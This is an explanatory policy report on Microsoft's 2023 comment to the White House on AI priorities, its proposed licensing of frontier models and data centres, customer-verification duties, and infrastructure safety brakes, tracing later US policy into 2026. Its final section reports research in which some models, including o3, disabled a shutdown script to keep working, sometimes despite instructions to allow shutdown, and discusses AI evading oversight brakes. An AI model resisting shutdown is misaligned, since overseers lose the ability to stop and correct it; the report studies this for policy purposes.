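# Microsoft's 2023 filing to the White House on national AI priorities, and what became of its call for licensing

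## The White House request and Microsoft's answer

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, issued a request for information on what the national priorities for artificial intelligence should be. Federal agencies use such requests to invite public comment before they make policy. Microsoft sent a comment (the filing). It had already published its views in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), a policy paper (the blueprint) which proposes that the government license the most powerful AI models. Licensing would make it unlawful to develop or deploy such a model without a regulator's permission. The rules would have covered Microsoft's own data centres and its close partner OpenAI, the developer of GPT-4.

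On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for licensing before a Senate subcommittee. OSTP dated its request 23 May. Microsoft published the blueprint on 25 May and endorsed Altman's call in it. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Microsoft executives had recently met senior Biden officials. The request appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 26 May, and comments closed on 7 July. Microsoft wrote the blueprint partly in response to an earlier White House call for safety commitments from AI companies, not as a reply to OSTP.

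### What OSTP asked

OSTP wanted the comments for a National AI Strategy meant to give the federal government a common approach to AI's risks and benefits. OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains 29 questions. Eight are about rights, safety and national security, five about equity and civil rights, three about democracy and civic participation, seven about economic growth and jobs, and five about public services. The last is an invitation to raise anything else.

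In question 3, OSTP asked whether voluntary or mandatory oversight would reduce risk, and whether other sectors offered models to follow, such as registration, certification or licensing. Several more questions touched on subjects in the blueprint. OSTP asked how to apply the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to large language models. It also asked what to do about AI-generated content and how to protect people's rights when agencies buy AI systems. Question 23, on how to keep the market for advanced AI competitive, was more awkward for a company proposing licences, since licences can also keep rivals out. No question dealt with preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. OSTP mentioned states only in question 28, as possible users of AI in their own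 public services.

A comment in such a docket has little legal force. When an agency proposes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to consider the comments before issuing the final version. OSTP had not proposed a rule. It promised to consider every comment, but it made responses voluntary and warned that they could not form a binding contract with the government. OSTP also could not have set up Microsoft's licensing regime itself, because the blueprint calls for new laws and a new agency, which only Congress can create. A commenter could still put a proposal of up to ten pages before the people drafting the strategy, and rivals and legislators could read it too.

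### What Microsoft proposed

Searches by docket number and on Microsoft's sites turned up no copy of the filing, so the proposals described here come from the five-point blueprint unless another document is named.

Microsoft first promised to apply the NIST framework to all its AI services and to have experts independent of the product teams attack its high-risk systems before release in search of faults, a practice known as red teaming. It also wanted an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from suppliers that had attested to meeting a minimum standard based on the framework. These are systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. A new programme office at NIST could set the minimum standard, while other agencies wrote standard contract terms and trained purchasing officials.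 Agencies could also be required to follow the framework when developing their own AI.

The White House could have adopted this part of the blueprint faster than the rest, since it needed no new statute. It was also mild, because suppliers would attest to their own compliance. Microsoft described its internal standard as already closely aligned with the framework, so compliance would have cost it less than it would have cost a supplier starting from nothing.

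The second point concerned AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. Microsoft wanted the law to require built-in safety brakes that would let people slow, disengage or stop the AI.

In its third and largest point, Microsoft divided legal duties by layer of technology. It thought existing law would mostly be enough for applications, which people use directly. For example, a bank that may not discriminate in mortgage lending may not do so with the help of AI either. But Microsoft wanted regulators to hire more AI experts. Developers can build many different applications on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Microsoft wanted licences only for the few foundation models at or near the frontier, which it called highly capable models. To identify them, it suggested starting with a compute threshold, which applies a rule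 to models trained with more than a set amount of calculation. The data centres that run these models would need licences too.

Microsoft borrowed "know your customer" (KYC) from banking, a duty to verify who customers are and watch for suspicious use. It extended this to three duties, called KY3C: know your cloud, your customers and your content. The content duty would mean labelling AI-generated video or audio, which is relevant to OSTP's question about AI-generated material and democracy.

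In its remaining points, Microsoft asked less of other companies. It promised an annual report on how it governs its AI, and supported a national registry of high-risk systems that the public could inspect. It argued that university researchers needed far more computing power. OSTP had covered this subject only lightly because it had recently held a separate consultation on research. Finally, Microsoft proposed partnerships between government and business to use AI on social problems, including the protection of democracy, training in AI skills and environmental sustainability.

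### The comment to the Commerce Department

The closest federal filing is Microsoft's June 2023 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA had asked in April how to hold AI developers and users accountable, with audits and licensing among the options. OSTP told people who had already answered NTIA that it would consider their answers for the National AI Strategy, so Microsoft's comment was also input to the strategy.

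Two press summaries outline the filing. Torres, in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*, gave its length as 16 pages and listed six recommendations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability* lists the same six in slightly different words. The recommendations include much of the blueprint, but in a different order of importance.

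| Subject | Blueprint, May 2023 | Comment to NTIA, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Build on it, and make federal suppliers attest to it | Build on it, to spread impact assessments and red teaming |
| Licensing | Highly capable models and the data centres that run them | Foundation models and infrastructure providers |
| Safety brakes | A point of its own | Not among the six recommendations |
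| Transparency | Annual company report, public registry, labels on AI content | Public registry, labels on AI content |
| Expertise in government | Part of the point on law and regulation | A recommendation of its own |
| Research | Computing power for universities and nonprofits | Better benchmarks, explainable models, study of how people interact with AI |
| International work | A goal of the licensing regime | A recommendation of its own, on shared standards |
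| Public-private partnerships | A point of its own | Not among the six recommendations |

The missing safety brakes may mean little, because NTIA had asked about accountability and Microsoft could have discussed infrastructure later in its 16 pages. The wording on licences is harder to interpret. In the blueprint, Microsoft carefully limited them to a few frontier models, but Search Engine Journal wrote of licensing for "foundation models" in general. Torres mentioned licences in her account of OpenAI's comment but not in her account of Microsoft's. These differences probably arose because a journalist shortened a long document, rather than because Microsoft changed its policy within three weeks.

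Microsoft's position seems to have stayed the same through the summer, since later in July Microsoft (2023) again promised to support a licensing regime and expanded KYC duties. A filing sent to OSTP by 7 July most likely took that position too. It must have been much shorter than the NTIA comment or the policy half of the blueprint, though, because both exceed OSTP's ten-page limit.

### The other comments, and the strategy

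Commenters wrote to OSTP under docket number OSTP-TECH-2023-0007. The Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, filed its comment on the last day. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 491 comments and reported that Google and IBM strongly opposed a single AI "super regulator". IBM wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses of AI, each in its own field, with no rules for the technology itself. Microsoft agreed with much of this on applications but disagreed on the underlying models, for which the blueprint proposes a new regulator.

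Support for stricter rules came mostly from outside the industry. According to TechTarget's *White House receives feedback on national AI priorities*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group, wanted binding legal standards and a ban on some systems, including mass facial surveillance. The Federation of American Scientists asked for risk assessments of frontier models before deployment, which would be mandatory for models that had received federal funding. One of the licence conditions Microsoft had in mind was similar, but the federation's mandate would have covered far fewer developers if most frontier models were privately funded.

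*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on how much such comments bring to regulators, drawn from the citations in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Businesses cited research articles 83% less often than websites. About half of business comments cited the company's own material, but other organisations also cited their own, and the differences between groups were not reliable.

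The researchers tested the worry that companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can, which is called "information capture". They found little support for it in public comments alone. Citation counts are a limited test, however, because they do not measure what a company knows that others do not. Microsoft had built the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, and it offered governments its specialised knowledge to help them decide which models should need a licence. A regulator that relied on that help would be letting a future licensee set the scope of the licensing rules.

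Evidence on whether comments change policy is mixed. In earlier work that Tran and colleagues review, Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Both findings are about rulemaking, where researchers can compare the proposed rule with the final one, which they can't do for OSTP's request.

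NTIA's consultation at least ended in a document. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (NTIA, 2024) counts more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations, and nearly half of those from industry. An NTIA employee read every comment. Goodman (2024) was the principal author of the full report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, which made eight recommendations, some of them similar to Microsoft's. The government should keep registries of high-risk AI deployments, and its suppliers should adopt sound risk management for the AI they use in federal contracts.

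NTIA did not go as far as the blueprint on licences. It recommended that agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems where needed, in some cases with certification before release, but it proposed no general licensing regime for frontier models. It also left open whether existing or new agencies should do the work across sectors. Even where the recommendations match, Microsoft's influence is hard to establish because the blueprint drew on ideas already current in government, including the NIST framework.

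The National AI Strategy is harder to trace. After the comment period closed, TechTarget reported that the White House still planned to use the comments for the strategy. In March 2024 NTIA listed the administration's main steps on AI since the previous April, including voluntary commitments from AI developers and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. NTIA did not mention a National AI Strategy. The order dealt with safety, competition, workers, equity and the government's own use of AI, which covered most of what OSTP had asked about. It probably took the strategy's place in practice. The Trump administration then produced its own AI Action Plan, which OpenAI (2025) welcomed in an October comment to a new OSTP consultation.

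## Licences for the most capable models

Microsoft's case for licences rested on its experience with large models. Some abilities appeared in bigger models that developers had not predicted and could not have observed in smaller versions. Testing before release did not always find them, and Microsoft wrote in the blueprint that it had sometimes learned a model's limits only through controlled releases to users. It thought American developers had so far held themselves to high safety standards, but it did not want to rely on self-restraint because some developers would be malicious and others would underestimate the dangers.

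### How the licence would work

Under Microsoft's proposal, a company would need a licence from a new regulator to develop or deploy a highly capable model. Microsoft gave the regime three goals. The first was to make development and deployment safe and secure. The second was to keep information flowing between licence holders and the regulator, so that both could act on important developments in time. The third was to give countries a basis for cooperation, because anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training that store its abilities) can easily copy them across a border.

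The developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run. It would then assess the model's risks, especially any dangerous or breakthrough capabilities. Its own staff and outside experts would test the model extensively before release, with several checkpoints. How widely the developer could release the model would depend on the assessed risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. After release, the developer would keep checking that the safeguards worked and that people stayed in control of the model.

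According to a chart in the blueprint, the licence would allow deployment for "permitted uses" in a licensed data centre, so the regulator could presumably approve a model for some purposes and not others.

Microsoft did not say on what grounds the regulator could refuse a licence. It listed what a developer must do, but not which results would count as failure. Suppose testers find that a model can help an amateur write malware, and that its safeguards block most such requests but not all. The regulator would need a rule for how much remaining risk to accept, and the blueprint has none. It also includes no deadline for decisions, right of appeal or penalties.

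Microsoft asked for both a licence to develop a model and advance notice, without explaining how they fit together. This leaves it unclear whether a company would have to wait for permission before training, as a licence would require, or could give notice and go ahead unless the regulator had some power to stop it. Microsoft did describe all this as early ideas that needed more work.

### The threshold problem

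Training compute is a convenient way to decide which models need a licence, because a developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and hours it plans to use. But Microsoft called compute an imperfect proxy for capability and doubted that the proxy would last. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

A licensing threshold based on training compute could within a year miss models as capable as those it first covered. Microsoft proposed no figure, so this example uses 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold the Biden administration later used for a different rule. A company that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would need a licence. If the training compute needed for a given ability fell threefold in a year, a rival could build an equally able model the next year with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold,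 without needing a licence.

To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, the regulator would have to lower it to about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Each cut would probably bring in more developers, including smaller ones that Microsoft wanted to exempt.

A compute threshold can also catch the wrong models. Experts told Axios that more computing power does not necessarily mean more risk. Risk also depends, for example, on the quality of the training data and on whether a model can use the internet. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a developer of open models, said regulators first had to know exactly what they were measuring. He wanted more money for NIST to develop ways to measure risk.

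For the long term, Microsoft proposed a threshold based on a model's capabilities. The regulator would define the abilities that matter for safety and security, or that are so new that people need to understand them better before going further. Microsoft wanted this threshold to replace the compute threshold "in short order".

This would fix the problem in the illustration but create another, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A regulator would probably still need a compute threshold to decide who must give notice of training, and could then use capability tests to decide whether a model can be released.

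### Small firms and open models

The most common objection was that licences would protect large companies from competition. Engine and the Center for American Entrepreneurship (2023), two nonprofits that speak for start-ups, told OSTP that mandatory licensing would probably create a "regulatory moat". Large companies have compliance teams and more revenue to cover the cost. A typical start-up at the earliest funding stage has about $55,000 a month to spend, and if it raised prices to pay for compliance, its customers could switch to a larger rival. The two groups preferred voluntary certification with a "safe harbour", which would give participating companies some legal protection.

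They also pointed to a survey in which more than 100 European start-ups and investors predicted that the EU's AI Act would slow innovation. The survey is weak evidence, because the respondents had an interest in the outcome and were predicting the effects of a law that was not yet in force.

The objection is weaker against Microsoft's plan than against licensing in general. A company with $55,000 a month cannot train a frontier model, so it would build its product on someone else's model and would not need a licence. The plan would mainly burden challengers that can afford to train near the frontier but lack a large company's legal staff. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if fewer challengers meant higher prices for the models they use.

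Supporters of licensing replied that the burden could be light. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Axios that he had something closer to disclosure in mind, since a regime only major corporations could satisfy would defeat the purpose. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said there was a way for companies with fewer resources to comply, but he didn't describe it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators in September 2023 that the government should license only risky systems and make sure the licences were not costly to obtain.

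A low fee would not make Microsoft's licence cheap, because most of the cost would come from outside testing, repeated checkpoints, monitoring and any delay while the regulator decides. Hawley's lighter version would cost less, but disclosure alone would not give the regulator control over deployment. The government could pay for the testing itself, which would help challengers without weakening the rules, but the blueprint does not propose this.

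Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to license. Axios reported fears that licensing would harm them first, because a licence holder probably needs a single point of control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Meta's open model LLaMA the "canary in the coal mine". Brooks said Stability AI could be open about a model's performance and risks but could not know exactly how the wider community would use it.

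Microsoft's threshold would have exempted most open models in 2023. But a highly capable open model could hardly have met the licence conditions, because its developer can't keep it in a licensed data centre or reliably monitor it once other people run their own copies. Supporters of licensing see that loss of control as a reason for the rule. Whether it justifies a near-ban depends on how dangerous the most capable open models are. With a fixed compute threshold, the near-ban might not last long anyway. In the illustration, an equally capable open model could be released lawfully without a licence a year later.

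### Regulating uses instead

IBM objected to licensing models at all. Its representative, Montgomery (2023), testified at the same Senate hearing as Altman and compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, and the rules for desks and airplanes do not depend mainly on the wrench. In its comment to OSTP, which Axios quoted, IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle" for the many companies that build, adapt and sell AI. It also argued that licensing would not keep up as understanding of the technology's risks changed.

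IBM argued that existing regulators already understood fields such as finance, health and transport. Google, like IBM, opposed a single AI regulator. According to MeriTalk, Google did ask for a new White House council on AI security and competitiveness, but its purpose would be to look for gaps in research and development.

The wrench comparison works best for harms that arise in a regulated business, such as discrimination in lending, and there Microsoft agreed with IBM. It fits highly capable models less well, if Microsoft was right that they surprise their own developers. A criminal who uses a model to attack computer networks will not ask any agency to approve that use, so rules on uses would apply only after the harm. A check before release could help prevent the harm if testers found the dangerous ability.

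The case for a new agency is weaker than the case for some check on models. Congress could authorise an existing department to issue licences, and that department could draw on other agencies' expertise.

BSA, a trade group for makers of business software that lists Microsoft and IBM as members, did not ask for licences either. Its *Comments on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request* (2023) answered OSTP's question about licensing by supporting a law that would require impact assessments for high-risk AI systems. Developers and users would document each system's purpose, its known limits and the steps taken to reduce risk, but nobody would need permission to release a model. BSA's position is weak evidence about Microsoft's sincerity, because a group with IBM among its members could hardly have endorsed licensing. Still, Microsoft's main proposal lacked the support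 of a lobby that it helped to fund.

Other business groups were at least as cautious:

- The Software & Information Industry Association wanted any restrictions to target worrying uses of foundation models, not their development. SIIA (2023) noted that well over two dozen open language models were already available. It did praise the Food and Drug Administration, which must authorise AI-enabled medical devices before companies can sell them. That is a form of licensing, but for a particular use.
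- TechNet (2023), a network of technology executives, backed standards developed by industry. It thought mandatory outside audits premature because AI auditors had no established system of credentials.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) preferred voluntary frameworks. For higher-risk uses it accepted that developers might publish a certification of the standards they hold themselves to.

TechNet's point about auditors also applies to Microsoft's plan, which relied on outside experts to test models before release. In 2023 the regulator would have had to decide whose tests to trust.

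### From reporting to voluntary review

President Biden adopted something close to Microsoft's first requirement in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about current or planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of red teaming. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

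Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This lower threshold partly addressed the complaint that a model's risk does not track the compute used to train it. But the order created no licence, and a company could release a model without the department's approval even after reporting alarming test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

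Pre-release testing by agreement continued after the change of president. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces it to the Biden administration. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now tests models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Microsoft has submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

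On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its release. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that officials use classified benchmarking to decide which models are covered. This test is closer to the capability threshold Microsoft wanted than to a compute threshold, but outsiders can't inspect it. Developers can ask the government during development whether a model qualifies, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

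The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A commentator in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* saw no obvious basis in existing national-security law for forcing companies to submit models. BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, welcomed the voluntary approach, which matched BSA's position in 2023. But Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to make the protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

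The review may be less voluntary than it looks. A legal analysis on Mondaq warned that a company that stayed out would risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The administration completed its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The public therefore could not see which models the framework covered. Nor could they know what the government would treat as a failed review, because the blueprint had left the grounds for refusal open.

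Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents. The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

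Congress had not passed a licensing law by early December 2026, but it had several proposals. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three later proposals, each with a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models:

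| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and liability for developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, is the closest to the licence Microsoft proposed. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act goes further towards defining when the government may refuse a release, because models would have to meet its safety standards even before a company used them internally. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect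 only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

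## Duties on data centres: licences, customer checks and safety brakes

A regulator that licensed highly capable models would still have to find out who was building them. Microsoft proposed doing this through data centres, which the blueprint calls "an effective control point". In 2023, training a frontier model required a large site full of specialised chips. Few companies could build such a site, and it would be hard to hide. Microsoft's supercomputer in Iowa, for example, had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips.

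The argument is weaker once training is over. Microsoft acknowledged that running a finished model still takes advanced data centres, but not the same highly specialised equipment. A thief who copied the weights would therefore need much less hardware than the developer did, and a regulator that watched only the largest sites might miss the thief. Microsoft was also inconsistent about which sites it wanted licensed. A chart in the blueprint covers training and deployment, but the passage on enforcement covers data centres used for "testing or deployment". To catch unlicensed training runs, the regulator would need the chart's broader version.

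### The data-centre licence

To get a licence, an operator would have to meet technical requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly comply with export controls. Microsoft compared this with the regulation of telecommunications networks.

The operator would then have continuing duties to protect models from attack, exchange threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator, and identify who was using a model for sensitive purposes. It might also help enforce export controls, and it would need a way to stop an AI system that ran critical infrastructure.

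Microsoft also suggested a duty on operators to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. This would help the regulator find developers who had not applied for a licence. Suppose a customer rents 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a leading chip in 2023. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold used as an example earlier, would take 10^7 seconds. That is about 116 days, and the operator could hardly overlook a customer using so many chips for that long.

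But if the customer divided the work equally among four operators, each would see only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and none would reach the threshold. Dividing a training run is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results, but the regulator would be safer if it could combine reports from different operators. The regulator would also get false alarms, because a popular application can keep thousands of chips busy without training anything. This is probably why Microsoft wanted a report to lead to an investigation and not straight to a penalty.

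### Know your cloud, your customers and your content

In the blueprint, Microsoft only sketched who would owe each of the three KY3C duties. Smith (2023) was more specific in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Know your cloud | The developer of a highly capable model | Use only licensed data centres |
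| Know your customer | The data-centre operator, and in some cases the model developer or the application provider | Know who is using the model, at least for high-risk or sensitive purposes |
| Know your content | The company that deploys the AI system | Tell people when AI has produced or altered images, audio or video, at least where there is a significant risk of harm |

Developers and operators would answer to the regulator for the cloud and customer duties, while the content duty would protect the public directly. Microsoft was already preparing to use an industry standard called C2PA to attach signed information about origin to images from two of its products. Such labels help when the company making the content is honest, but someone who wants to deceive voters can use a tool that adds no label, or remove the label afterwards.

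The customer duty is the closest to the banking rule. Besides checking identities, American banks must assess the risk each customer presents and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Smith said leading cloud companies already did some of this by looking for malicious users, closing their accounts and checking new accounts for signs of fraud.

The comparison with banking works better for checking identities than for spotting misuse. A bank can see the payments it has to monitor, but a data-centre operator can see how much computing a customer buys and often not what the customer does with it. Business customers would object if the operator read their data. A model developer or application provider may see more.

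AI services also tend to have more companies between the supplier and the final user. Suppose a hospital uses a start-up's application, which runs on an OpenAI model in Microsoft's data centre. Microsoft knows the start-up, the start-up knows the hospital, and only the hospital knows which doctor typed the request. If each company checks only its direct customer, the regulator may have to search three sets of records to trace one misuse. But if Microsoft must know every user, the start-up has to give its customer list to a company that sells competing applications.

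Microsoft wrote in the blueprint that more thought was needed about who should collect and keep customer data in different situations. Smith added that lawmakers would have to weigh security against privacy and freedom of expression. These choices determine how much personal information the system collects and who can use it.

### The Commerce Department's customer rule

The government was working on customer checks for cloud companies before Microsoft proposed them. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Foreign hackers were hard to track because they rented American servers and quickly replaced them with new ones.

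Microsoft opposed the idea in November 2021, about a year and a half before the blueprint recommended KYC for AI. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse* (Friedman, 2021) reported that Microsoft and Google asked the department to back away from the plan, arguing that their existing measures already served its aims, and that BSA doubted the benefits would exceed the costs.

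President Biden's Executive Order 14110 then added AI training to the plan. The department set out the details in January 2024 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the agency that runs export controls. Providers would have to:

- collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, which identify internet connections;
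- verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign person who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it;
- decide in advance when to refuse, monitor or close an account if they could not verify the customer;
- tell the department when they knew that a foreign customer might train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

A provider could not avoid the reporting duty by deliberately ignoring the evidence, because the bureau's definition of knowledge included conscious disregard of known facts. The rule would also cover American resellers, and providers would have to make their foreign resellers verify customers too.

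Much of this resembles the rules for banks, which also apply a 25% ownership test and require a reasonable belief about a customer's identity rather than certainty. But banks must collect an identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number. The bureau left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

The rule differed from Microsoft's proposal mainly in whom it covered. Microsoft wanted checks on anyone using highly capable models for sensitive purposes, wherever they came from. The rule would have required checks on foreign customers of ordinary cloud services, even those on free trials. Americans would not have been checked, even if they used frontier models for sensitive purposes.

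The bureau received 522 comments, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters warned that legitimate AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule ignored which companies had access to customer information, the same problem Microsoft had left unsolved. BSA wanted reports on AI only when a foreign customer used a very large amount of training compute, such as 10^26 operations, which would have been closer to the blueprint.

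Commentators also disagreed over whether identity checks would stop determined hackers, who can lie about who they are. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank, saw more promise in letting providers run programmes to deter abuse instead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favoured introducing identity checks first and then improving them in consultation with providers. Checks can be useful even if skilled hackers evade them, because false identities take time and money to set up and can leave evidence. But the checks are harder to justify when millions of harmless customers must also hand over their details.

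Microsoft filed its own comment on 29 April 2024. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reported that the company wanted the bureau to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". The blueprint had proposed customer checks only in certain cases, so the comment does not directly contradict it. Still, Microsoft was more willing to support KYC as a principle for a few frontier models than as a duty across its cloud business, where it would cost much more.

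The proposal had not become a final rule by March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. By then Trump had revoked Order 14110, the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had issued in 2021.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security took another route to controlling remote computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires export licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*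 (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around controls on shipping chips.

This measure is separate from the 2024 proposal and does not require every cloud provider to identify its foreign customers. But in practice, an operator that wants the chips will probably need to know who ultimately owns its large customers. The new rule also comes close to Microsoft's suggestion that data centres help enforce export controls, although the licence covers the chips and not the safe running of the data centre.

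### Safety brakes for infrastructure

Microsoft based the idea of a safety brake on the elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis cut the cable of his elevator in front of a crowd in New York to show that a brake would catch it. Cities later made such brakes compulsory. Microsoft wanted governments to do the same for AI that controls critical infrastructure, in four steps:

1. The government would define the class of high-risk systems that need brakes.
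2. Developers would design the brakes into those systems. Each system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people should be able to disengage or switch it off if it misbehaves.
3. Operators would test and monitor the systems to make sure that people stayed in control.
4. Operators would run the systems only in licensed data centres, which would provide a second way to intervene.

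For the first step, Microsoft suggested starting with systems that affect large networks, process or direct physical inputs and outputs, act at least partly on their own, and pose a significant risk of large-scale harm. A chatbot that answers a water company's customers would not qualify.

Smith did not want to wait for legislation. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (June 2023), he proposed including safety brakes in a voluntary code for the G7 group of large economies.

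An electricity grid shows how the plan might work. Supply has to match demand from second to second, or the grid's frequency drifts and equipment begins to disconnect. An AI system that sets the output of a utility's power stations and large batteries would meet all four criteria: it affects a whole network, controls physical equipment, acts partly on its own and could cause a blackout.

Suppose that one evening, as demand rises, the AI wrongly orders several power stations to cut their output by a total of 500 megawatts. The first brake is a separate program in the application that checks every order against limits set by engineers. It blocks the order, disconnects the AI and alerts the control room. The second brake does not depend on this software. If a faulty update has disabled the program as well, the control room sees the frequency fall and calls the data centre, where staff cut the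 AI's connection to the grid.

Data-centre staff know much less about the grid than the utility does, so they need a clear rule on when to act. Microsoft expected utilities, data-centre operators and regulators to coordinate closely, but it did not say who could order the second brake. That should be settled before an emergency. An attacker who learned to trigger the brake could also use it to shut off the grid's controller when it was most needed.

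Even a brake that works perfectly can leave a system without the control it still needs. An elevator is fairly safe once it stops, but a power grid still has to balance supply and demand after its controller is shut off. Automatic equipment at power stations can steady the frequency for a while, but then engineers or another program must take over.

The utility could keep a conventional control program ready and have its engineers practise using it. Microsoft's four steps include testing but do not specifically require a backup controller. The utility would need a backup more if the AI let it run its power lines closer to their limits, because an older program might not handle such small margins. A grid can probably lose its AI controller safely if the utility pays for a working replacement, though the utility may also have to give up some of the AI's efficiency.

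### Whether the brakes would hold

Microsoft itself raised a harder objection in the blueprint, that a system more capable than people might work around its brakes or predict how people would respond. In response, it cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which had found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude lacked the abilities needed to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down.

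That was reasonable evidence about two models in early 2023, but it did not settle the question for more capable ones. Microsoft acknowledged this when it called for continued research and testing across the industry.

Later experiments by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, make the worry more concrete. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), its researchers gave models simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes kept working by disabling the shutdown script, which they could access. In some runs they did so even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The results show that developers cannot assume a model will not interfere with a brake it can access, but they do not show that a model could defeat a brake on separate equipment.

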